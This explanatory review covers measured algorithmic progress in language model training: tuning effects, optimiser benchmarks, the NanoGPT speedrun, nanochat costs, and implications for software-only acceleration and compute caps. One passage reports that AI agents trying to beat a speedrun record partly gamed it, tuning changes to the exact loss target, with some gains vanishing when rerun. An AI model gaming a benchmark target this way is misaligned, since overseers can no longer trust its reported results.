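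Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a performance target by fitting a statistical model to more than a hundred image recognition models, the approach that Ho and colleagues later adapted for language. They found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI points out that this interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two results are compatible.

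Estimates for language models are sensitive in the same way. The direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months. Over nine years, the fastest would give a gain of more than 300,000-fold and the slowest a gain of about 150-fold. The main formula avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes that the gain is nearly the same at every level of performance.

### Poorly tuned baselines

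Erdil and Besiroglu used results from the original publications and left out later re-implementations, because these may benefit from better software. This keeps the comparison historically accurate, but it also preserves any mistakes the original developers made in choosing settings such as the learning rate. If early models had worse settings than later ones, some of the measured algorithmic progress will be due to better tuning.

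Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that tuning could matter more than architecture. They used an automatic search to choose the settings for LSTMs and two newer recurrent networks, giving each the same number of parameters. These are perplexities on Penn Treebank, one of the three tests behind the headline rate:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
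|---|---|---|
| LSTM, published in 2014 | 10 million | 82.7 |
| Recurrent highway network, published in 2016 | 24 million | 65.4 |
| Network designed by automated search, published in 2016 | 25 million | 64.0 |
| LSTM, retuned in 2017 | 10 million | 59.6 |
| LSTM, retuned in 2017 | 24 million | 58.3 |

Melis and colleagues found that a tuned 10-million-parameter LSTM beat both newer architectures, although the published results suggest that these were a large advance on the LSTM. They think the newer architectures improved less when retuned because their developers had already tuned them more thoroughly. They consider this nearly unavoidable when developing a new model.

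Perplexity fell from 82.7 to 59.6 without a larger model or a new architecture. If each year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, this fall is worth about three years, or a compute gain of more than 20-fold. Some of it came from changes other than tuning. The 2017 LSTM used one table of token vectors for both input and output, and without this its perplexity rose to 65.2. It also used a newer form of dropout, which made less difference.

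A result on WikiText-2, another of the three tests, isolates the effect of tuning better. A 10-million-parameter LSTM with settings chosen for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 83.2. When Melis and colleagues chose the settings for WikiText-2 itself, the same kind of LSTM reached 69.1. That drop equals nearly two years of progress at the headline rate. They say earlier researchers had been reusing their Penn Treebank settings on WikiText-2.

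Improvements like these are useful, but they don't justify claiming a 22,000-fold gain for large models. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are tiny, so good results on them depend heavily on preventing a model from memorising its training text. Developers who train on a large part of the web rarely have that problem, which is why the LSTM in the scaling experiments needed no dropout. The headline rate may therefore include several years of progress on a problem that large training runs don't have. Ho and colleagues also have relatively little data from before 2017, which gives each poorly tuned early model more influence on the trend.

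However, poor tuning inflates the trend only if it became less common, and recent models have this problem too. Wen, Hall and colleagues examined a GPT-3-based recipe that several research teams had used as the baseline for testing new optimisers (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025). For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast, equivalent to as much as eight months of progress at the headline rate.

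Wen and colleagues compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, tuning each one with equal care. Developers had claimed that such optimisers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In this comparison, the largest speedup was 1.4 times, and it fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Copying settings from one optimiser to another would have been unfair because the best settings differ. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine settings or groups of settings that researchers should tune before they treat AdamW as a strong baseline.

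Researchers can tune optimisers carefully and still disagree about which is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) made a similar comparison with models of up to 720 million parameters and ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that paper's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches of text. Optimiser gains also don't always shrink. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon needed about 10% less text than AdamW would have at 1.2 billion parameters, but a version that keeps the size of the parameter grids fixed had a 20–30% advantage, which grew with longer training.

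These optimisers are too recent to have affected the headline rate, but badly tuned baselines can also inflate the total obtained by adding up published gains for individual innovations. Correcting those gains would widen the gap between the total and the headline rate, while correcting for poor tuning in the early models behind the headline rate would narrow it.

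## The case that the tests leave improvements out

The measured gains may also fall short of the headline rate because the tests cover too few innovations. Gundlach and colleagues tested a handful of well-known components and used published estimates for three more. Developers may have made dozens of other improvements that they never published, or that outsiders can't easily test in a small model.

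### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei's description of frequent, small compute multipliers fits this picture. In his January 2025 essay, he guesses that algorithmic progress is now about 4x a year. If the gains multiply, a company needs about eight 1.2x multipliers a year, or two 2x multipliers, to keep up that rate.

He doesn't show how he arrived at 4x. He starts from a rate of 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper by his team, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. He thinks progress has probably sped up since then, and he notes that the older figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. His 4x is therefore broader than the headline rate. It seems to include running a model more efficiently on the same chips, and it may also include better chips.

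Even if the guess is right, it is weak evidence about the decade behind the 22,000-fold figure, because Amodei applies the 4x to recent years, naming 2023 and 2024. His older rate of 1.68x a year compounds to only about 107-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, not far above the 76-fold total from small-scale tests.

Outsiders can't test methods that companies keep secret, but they can look for models that do better than their published recipes suggest. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with roughly 10 times less compute. The commenter saw nothing in the Gopher paper that obviously explained this. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that the training text could explain it, since Gopher's developers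 had about 20 times as much text from books. He also accepts that DeepMind may have had better unpublished methods or settings.

### What a count of operations misses

Training compute depends on the number of parameters and tokens, so it doesn't change when engineers make the same operations run faster. For example, raising utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves) from 30% to 60% halves the training time but leaves the FLOP count the same.

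Low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. Chips can process numbers faster when each one uses fewer bits. The documentation on Mintlify for nanochat, a small open-source training project, recommends 8-bit arithmetic because it makes each training step much faster, even though the model learns slightly less per step. A test that counts only operations would show this useful change as a small loss.

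However, neither kind of improvement can explain the gap, because the headline rate is also based on parameters and tokens. If better utilisation lets a developer train a larger model for the same money, Ho and colleagues' formula attributes the lower loss to extra compute.

Long-context methods are better candidates because they can lower the loss itself. The original Transformer could in principle process passages of any length, but attention has to store information about every earlier token, and beyond a fairly short length the memory this takes would bring utilisation close to zero. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, needs much less memory but makes predictions somewhat worse, though later designs recovered most of the lost quality. A test on short passages detects the worse predictions but misses the main benefit of such a method, which is to make longer passages practical.

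Byrnes considers these methods probably very important but can't say how much they contributed. He is also puzzled that Gundlach and colleagues came close to explaining the whole headline gain without long-context methods, which should have contributed something, so he suspects that their total contains some small errors. One of the paper's authors replied that several of the methods readers had listed are too recent for the period the paper covers, but multi-query attention is not.

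Other changes matter only in large runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. Its developers found that the assignment of tokens to experts can become unstable at large scale, especially late in training. They fixed this by gradually shrinking the adjustments that spread tokens evenly across the experts. They also rescaled the running total that each layer adds to, which otherwise grows with the number of layers. A small model that already trains smoothly might gain nothing from either change.

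Gundlach says much of the engineering work on large models is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", meaning that it lets developers train models that would otherwise be impractical to train. In the data behind the headline rate, much of that benefit would appear as growth in compute, so it wouldn't add to the gap.

### Ceilings and double counting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that engineering gains can't compound for long. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 30% can gain at most 3.3-fold from raising it. A number can't take up less than one bit, so reducing precision from 16 bits would gain at most 16-fold if each halving of the bits doubled the speed. The two gains multiply to about 53-fold at most, and real training runs stay far from both limits.

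Published figures for large runs show no steady rise in utilisation. The commenter on Byrnes's post lists 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Beam's developers report 21% in 2026. The chips and model designs differ too much for a close comparison, but it seems reasonable to think, as Byrnes does, that engineers work hard to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster and training runs use more of them.

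This work is easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5x compute multiplier, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% utilisation has already included the gain in the growth of compute. The same double counting can happen when a new chip supports lower-precision arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to use it. If the change cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.3, an analyst could credit the saving to the chip or to the method, and might credit it to both.

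Byrnes thinks Amodei's estimate probably contains a lot of double counting. He reads it as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds implausible. That reading is debatable, because Amodei offers 4x a year as a guess at the current rate. Five years at 1.68x a year followed by two at 4x would give a gain of only about 210-fold. Byrnes also says that he has no experience training language models and remains confused about what Amodei means.

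Estimates of progress since GPT-2 depend heavily on how gains are counted. METR (2026) reports that Whitfill found a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, while Gundlach found a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. They agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30- to 40-fold over seven years. The remaining gain is about 20-fold for Whitfill and only 2- to 3-fold for Gundlach. Part of this difference may come from Whitfill's use of fixed hardware. Old code that uses high-precision arithmetic wastes much of a modern chip's speed, so switching to lower precision on the same chip looks like a large software gain. If the comparison instead uses what developers paid at the time, much of that gain counts as better hardware.

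### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. At about $8 per chip-hour, the training cost roughly $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with a training run that took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

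Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | measured trend of about 30% a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | guess |
| Optimisations for the hardware | 2.5 | guess |
| Better data | 8 | guess |

The total rests on actual costs, but the hardware factor comes from a general trend that Epoch AI measured, not from the prices of these particular chips. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other three factors that would multiply to the right total, and he says he didn't check them in detail. He had first put the contribution of learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's recipe, at 3- to 5-fold, then raised it to about 10-fold after readers listed methods he had missed.

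The number of operations gives a partial check on Byrnes's split between fewer operations and cheaper ones. The documentation on Mintlify gives about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP for a three-hour nanochat run. Gundlach assumes that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, which would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. On these figures, nanochat needed 21 times fewer operations, and each operation cost 28 times less. Byrnes's factors imply 40 times fewer operations (5 × 8), each costing 15 times less (6 × 2.5). OpenAI didn't publish how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, so Gundlach thinks the token count could be three times too high or too low. The reduction in operations could then be anywhere from 7- to 62-fold, a range that includes Byrnes's 40-fold reduction.

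Gundlach made a similar estimate for 2019 to 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672. After allowing for hardware that was 10 times cheaper and 3 times fewer operations, he attributes a factor of about 2.25 to better use of the hardware. This is close to Byrnes's 2.5, but Gundlach's hardware figure assumes a peak speed for the H100 about twice what the chip reaches in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At the lower speed, hardware accounts for a factor of about 5 and better use of it for about 4.5. Gundlach says the true value could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large. He also thinks better text, with the amount held fixed, contributed only a factor of 2 to 4 over this period, well below Byrnes's 8.

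Nanochat is useful evidence about missing innovations because it is a complete recipe, including any small improvement its contributors chose to adopt, whether or not anyone had tested it separately. Yet even a 62-fold reduction in operations is far less than the reduction of more than 2,000-fold that the headline rate implies over seven years. Unlisted public improvements therefore don't seem to close the gap for a model of this size. However, the comparison leaves out secret methods and the switch from the LSTM, since GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and it uses benchmark scores instead of loss.

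### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of whether small gains add up, because contestants publish the code for each record. Under the February 2025 rules, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants have eight H100 chips and may not change the sequence of training tokens. Because results vary between runs, contestants must repeat the run often enough to show that the average loss meets the target of 3.28.

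| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | starting code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | tuned learning rate, rotary encoding |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | faster attention over longer passages |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | several changes to attention and the optimisers |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 77th record |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | hints from short sequences of tokens |

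In a second analysis, METR (2026) counts 82 records by April 2026, which together made training 33 times as fast. The last 63 records cut training time by 57%, although their average speed-up was only about 1.3% and no single record contributed more than 8%. METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, based on what two regular contestants said about how long their records had taken. At that rate, doubling the speed would take about 1,100 hours, which a company with many researchers could easily manage.

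The latest of these records fits less well with the idea that small gains dominate. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. He says this 6-fold speed-up from one method exceeds all the earlier improvements since 2025 combined. It is closer to Amodei's rare multiplier of 10 than to his frequent 1.2. Whether a much larger model would benefit as much is unknown.

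Most of the gain up to March 2026 came from techniques that originated outside the contest. METR used an AI system to help classify the records and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries had contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. Many of the improvements missing from small-scale tests may therefore be published methods that nobody has tested yet, rather than secrets.

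Wall-clock time includes gains that a FLOP count misses, but in this contest the two have mostly moved together. By February 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Gundlach estimates that savings unrelated to FLOP contributed only about 1.1-fold between 2024 and early 2026. That may be too low. In October 2024, contestants cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 12.0, a 1.27-fold gain, just by sharing Muon's calculations among the chips and updating the software. His estimate can be right only if later changes used the hardware less efficiently. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also attributes a sizeable share of later gains to engineering, which saved about 9 seconds, compared with about 19 from changes to the model and its training.

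The recorded time also excludes the time the software takes to prepare the code on its first run. In early 2025, this took around five minutes, longer than the three minutes of timed training. A change in the timing rules also added four seconds to one record, although the method stayed the same.

Another problem is that changes can be tuned to a test's target. When METR had AI agents try to beat a record from March 2026, some of their changes relied on the exact target, such as continuing past the planned end of training and stopping at the first check that reached a loss of 3.28. The contest's maintainer said he would reject these as brittle. Some of the agents' apparent gains also disappeared when METR repeated the runs.

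Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, scaled up a version from October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5-fold saving is smaller than the speedup at the original size, where records from the same date were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting code. Jordan expects some tricks not to scale, such as capping the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. But Beam's developers used a looser version of this cap in their 501-billion-parameter model, and other companies have adopted Muon for very large models.

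### How Beam's developers tested changes

A company that wants improvements to work in a large model can't rely on tests at a single small size. Beam's developers tried each change on a "ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below the final model's 23.4 billion. They kept tokens per active parameter constant and used a scaling law fitted to the existing recipe to measure each change's compute-equivalent gain at several sizes, so they could see whether the gain grew or shrank as the models got larger. They accepted a change only if it helped reliably across sizes without making training less stable or lowering benchmark scores. They tested changes to data and numerical precision in the same way.

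The final run would repeat some of its text several times, so a small model trained on fresh text would give a misleading result. The developers shrank each dataset in proportion to the length of the test run, which kept the number of repeats about the same. From time to time, they also combined many proposed changes and trained the next larger model on the ladder, which let them catch harmful interactions between changes early. If the result matched the projection, the combination became the new baseline. The final model's loss matched the prediction from the ladder.

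Even this procedure can miss small gains. The developers found that, because of random variation between runs, they could trust a measured change in efficiency only if it exceeded 5%. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for modern Transformers, a 5% change in compute changes the reducible loss by less than half a percent. Most of the later speedrun records, at about 1.3% each, would be undetectable individually on the ladder. Speedrun contestants can detect them because each run takes only a minute or two, so they can repeat it many times.

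Beam's developers also found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual components on a model about 140 times smaller than that, so the gains they measured could be lower or higher than the gains in models that developers actually train.

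## What each explanation predicts

Researchers proposed all five explanations to account for the same gap, so the gap itself can't show which one is right. But the explanations lead to different expectations about other measurements, such as how fast small models improve, or what happens in a year when training runs stop growing. The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounted for most of the gap:

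| Explanation | Progress at fixed small compute | Progress at the frontier | Loss against benchmark scores | A year in which training compute stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains grow with scale | slow | fast while training runs keep growing | both improve | almost no progress unless a new method arrives |
| Innovations strengthen one another | fast for complete recipes, slow for single changes | about as fast as at small compute | both improve | progress continues |
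| Better data | fast if the new text is used too | fast, though filtering may help less | benchmark scores improve faster than loss on fixed text | progress continues |
| The headline rate is inflated | slow | slow after subtracting the effect of compute | depends on the source of the bias | little progress |
| Tests leave improvements out | fast for complete recipes, slow for the tested components | fast, especially at companies with secret methods | both improve | progress continues |

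### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Tillman, who wrote Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, gives two figures based on the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, a developer whose training runs grew along with the trend for notable models would have gained 21,400-fold over the LSTM. A developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have gained 155-fold. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months.

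The doubling times depend on the starting date. Epoch AI reports the same results as a 2.23-fold gain per year, which implies a period of more than 12 years and a doubling time of about 10 months. Over that period, the 155-fold gain would amount to a doubling about every 20 months. Holding compute fixed halves the rate of progress with either starting date.

The coefficients in the latest version of the paper give a similar total. An LSTM would need about 62 times as much compute to match an older-style Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying this by the 2.6-fold gain from scale-invariant changes gives about 160. Chinchilla's recipe adds only about 7% at this scale. Without the switch from the LSTM, eight years of progress amounts to little more than a 2.6-fold gain, a doubling time of nearly six years.

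At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that they expect from ten years of Moore's law. (Their first version gave this figure for 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to square with the 155.)

All these figures come from fitted curves, and the LSTM curve has no data above about 10^17 FLOP. Direct comparisons of complete Transformer recipes are stronger evidence. Patel and Han found a joint gain from recipes and data of 1.57 times a year, Gundlach estimated 1.6 times a year for the NanoGPT speedrun, and nanochat's 21-fold reduction in operations since GPT-2 equals about 1.5 times a year. Expressed as continuous rates, these are all about half the headline rate. Complete recipes include any helpful interactions between innovations and many of the small improvements that component tests miss, so neither can account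 for most of the gap at this scale.

A rate of 1.5 times a year is still much faster than 2.6-fold in eight years, which is about 1.13 times a year. The few architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues count therefore can't explain all the progress after 2017, even for small models. Better data is the most likely source of the difference, since it produced most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment.

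Studies that track the smallest model to reach a fixed score find much faster progress. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher estimates 16× or 60× a year, depending on how he averages across capability levels. These results don't necessarily contradict slow progress at fixed compute, because the record-setting models often depend on larger ones. For example, the 50-fold reduction that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia cut down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilled the original into the smaller version, but the compute figure leaves out the original's training.

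### What compute explains at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance among the most capable models. They used a regression to predict a model's log-odds of answering MMLU-Pro questions correctly, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its score after correcting for guessing. The regression adds up the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus the model's own deviation from that total. Ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds by 0.79.

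They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
| Difference between individual models | -1.3 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The negative figure in the last row means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

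The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the total. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they left out all the models whose compute figures came from this source.

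This fits the prediction that progress at the frontier depends on growing compute, but it doesn't show why. The data start in late 2022, long after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so the benefit of the Transformer's steeper scaling curve would appear in them as an effect of compute. The main regression assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. When the researchers let the effect of compute vary over time, they found no significant change. So there is no sign that another innovation as important as the Transformer steepened the curve in those years, though a small change would be hard to detect.

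The same study found large differences in efficiency between models from the same company. After accounting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Models that one company releases in the same period probably have similar architectures, so better data is a natural explanation for the differences.

Post-training can also raise measured efficiency. The researchers matched 770 models on the main leaderboard to only 211 base models, and they generally gave a fine-tuned version the same token count as its base. So if fine-tuning raises a model's score, the model appears more efficient in the regression. Distillation and errors in the compute estimates can have the same effect.

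The estimates also depend on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the 41-fold difference becomes 186-fold, and shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Targeted training data or post-training would produce this pattern, but a general improvement in architecture probably wouldn't.

The data explanation also predicts that benchmark scores improve faster than loss. Consistent with this, most estimates based on benchmarks are higher than the threefold yearly gain estimated from loss, but they cover later years and include some post-training. Epoch AI adds that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work, though it expects this to inflate the estimates only somewhat.

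### When training compute stands still

In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If most gains came from using the same few innovations in larger runs, progress should have nearly stopped that year. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, although he adds that it could itself make the scaling curve steeper.

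His comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 holds compute roughly constant over about five years. It gave a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or roughly 40- to 4,000-fold in total. He estimated how much extra compute the older methods would have needed from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

Both models are Transformers, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM can't explain any of this improvement. Two other scale-dependent gains might explain some of it. By Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture of experts, and estimates of the gain from that design range from 2- to about 30-fold at this scale. Together, these changes would give a 6- to 90-fold gain, which could account for the low end of the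 range for this improvement but not the high end.

But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and the older models in the comparison are not. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about 10 times less pre-training compute. Removing that factor of 10 would lower the range from 2–5 times a year to about 1.3–3.2. This correction may be too large, because the 10-fold estimate comes from tests such as difficult science and mathematics questions. MMLU depends more on recalling facts, so reasoning probably helps less on it.

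Post-training also makes it hard to tell whether compute stayed constant. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates around $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Raising post-training spending from $2 million to $6 million increases the total by only 2%, so compute can appear constant even in a year when post-training grew rapidly.

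The gains from reasoning may also depend on earlier growth in scale. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, and a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from. Forethought therefore thinks this training probably works poorly below a certain scale, and cites studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. If this is right, a larger pre-training run could lead to progress a year or two later, while training compute is flat. Tillman says the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

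A company's total compute can grow even when the compute for its largest training run stays flat. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. The extra compute can go to experiments or to generating synthetic data, and the usual compute count for a finished model excludes both.

### Experiments that could settle the question

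Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that researchers have learned most of what they can from statistics on past models. They recommend experiments to measure how much progress comes from data and how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A single experiment could cover both by combining old and new recipes with old and new training text at several compute levels, up to 10^20 FLOP or more. Patel and Han's experiment had this design but stopped at 10^19 FLOP, used no LSTMs and compared models mainly by benchmark scores.

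The recipes should include a well-tuned LSTM, an early Transformer and a modern mixture of experts. The two explanations that involve the LSTM predict different results. If the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues continue to hold, the Transformer's gain should rise from about 14-fold over an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP to about 95-fold over one trained with 10^20. If the two curves become parallel just beyond the existing data, the gain at 10^20 will still be about 14-fold.

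With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^20 FLOP would train a model with about 900 million parameters on 18 billion tokens. At nanochat's cost per operation, this run would cost around $170, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost around $17,000. LSTMs would cost more because they process tokens one at a time, and tuning would multiply the number of runs, but a modest research budget could still cover the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues ran theirs on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

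Researchers have to tune every recipe equally thoroughly, because a poorly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer's gain appear to grow. The best settings may also depend on the training text, so researchers would need to tune each combination of recipe and data separately, at more than one size.

The old datasets are also small enough that large training runs would repeat them. A run of 10^20 FLOP would go through OpenWebText twice, and a run of 10^21 more than six times. Researchers would need to compare both the full datasets and equal-sized samples of each to separate the benefit of better text from the benefit of more text.

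Each model's loss should be measured on the same texts, including Wikipedia, and its benchmark scores should be measured before any post-training. If the gain from new recipes grows with compute on both the old and the new text, that would support the scale explanation. If new text raises benchmark scores much more than it lowers the loss, data could explain recent progress on benchmarks but not the 22,000-fold figure. If the newest recipe and text together still fall far short of the headline rate at 10^22 FLOP, either the headline rate is too high or companies have important unpublished methods. Testing those methods would require a company's cooperation.

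Ho and Whitfill also suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how many improvements each group finds. This would test whether compute limits the discovery of better methods as well as the gains from them. They accept that no small experiment can show what happens at the frontier, since that would take a frontier training run.

### What this means for a software-only acceleration

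Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and start a feedback loop, in which better methods produce better AI systems, which then find still better methods. In a "software intelligence explosion", this loop speeds up even if the amount of hardware stays the same.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. If doubling the cumulative research effort doubles the efficiency of the methods, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Each round of improvement comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1.

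Ho and Whitfill estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. At OpenAI, compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85. With weights of two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff, research input grew at about 1.15 a year. They use a rate of 1.1 for software efficiency, which is three times a year. Applying the same method to other rates of progress gives very different results:

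| Assumed rate of progress | r | r if hardware stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, the headline rate | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10 times a year, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 times a year, Tillman's rate at 10^18 FLOP | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The last column divides r by three because automated researchers would add labour but not compute. This penalty is fairly mild, because if research requires more compute, extra researchers eventually make no difference, whatever the value of r. The rates also come from different periods, so the table shows how much the answer depends on the measure of progress and is not a forecast.

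Writing for Epoch AI, Ho argues that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely. Existing models of the feedback loop attribute past software progress to research effort, sometimes together with the compute used for experiments. If much of that progress came from applying a few old inventions in larger training runs, these models overestimate what research alone can achieve. Automated researchers might find methods with large benefits at current scales, but Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, or people would have found them already. Reviewing the evidence made him consider an explosion less likely, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

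Tillman thinks scale dependence could support either a lower or a higher estimate. The argument for a lower estimate in Forethought's notes is much like Ho's, that past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rate suggests. The argument for a higher estimate is that the past becomes a poorer guide, because each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth using, and some of these could be far more powerful than any found so far. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might use algorithms that would be useless at 10^27.

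Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the experiments, drew different conclusions from the results. One concluded that a software-only explosion was unlikely, or would at least be slow. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody knows what a third change might do. A third reader argued that the remaining improvements are small enough to suggest that returns are already diminishing.

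The two sides are partly discussing different periods. Tillman's argument for a higher estimate applies mainly after a large increase in compute, so it gives little reason to expect an explosion with today's hardware, though it widens the range of possible outcomes later. Whichever side is right about scale, other limits could slow the loop. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, even millions of automated researchers would have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

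If better data drives most progress, the compute bottleneck may be weaker. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might be able to start an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. But Ho and Whitfill had earlier written that evidence for the data explanation could make an explosion less likely. They don't say why, but one possible reason is that good data often comes from human experts, whose work can't speed up as quickly as software. They also mention the counterargument that AI systems could filter text, check answers and write more varied problems themselves. Much of that work takes compute, so hardware would still limit progress, though less than before.

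### What this means for limits on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap the compute in any single training run. Forethought discusses one such proposal, an international agreement with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, which would gradually make the cap ineffective. It would therefore also ban some algorithmic research, although its proponents acknowledge that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

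Tillman replies that the 3-fold rate is too high for a world with capped training runs if most past gains depended on growing compute. A cap would then last longer, and the case for banning research would be weaker. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, 100 times the cap. The time until developers could reach it within the cap depends on the rate of progress:

| Rate of progress | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
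|---|---|
| 60 times a year, Scher's highest average | about 1 year |
| 3 times a year, the headline rate | about 4 years |
| 1.9 times a year, Tillman's rate at 10^18 FLOP | about 7 years |
| 1.57 times a year, Patel and Han's joint rate | about 10 years |
| 1.13 times a year, scale-invariant changes only | nearly 40 years |

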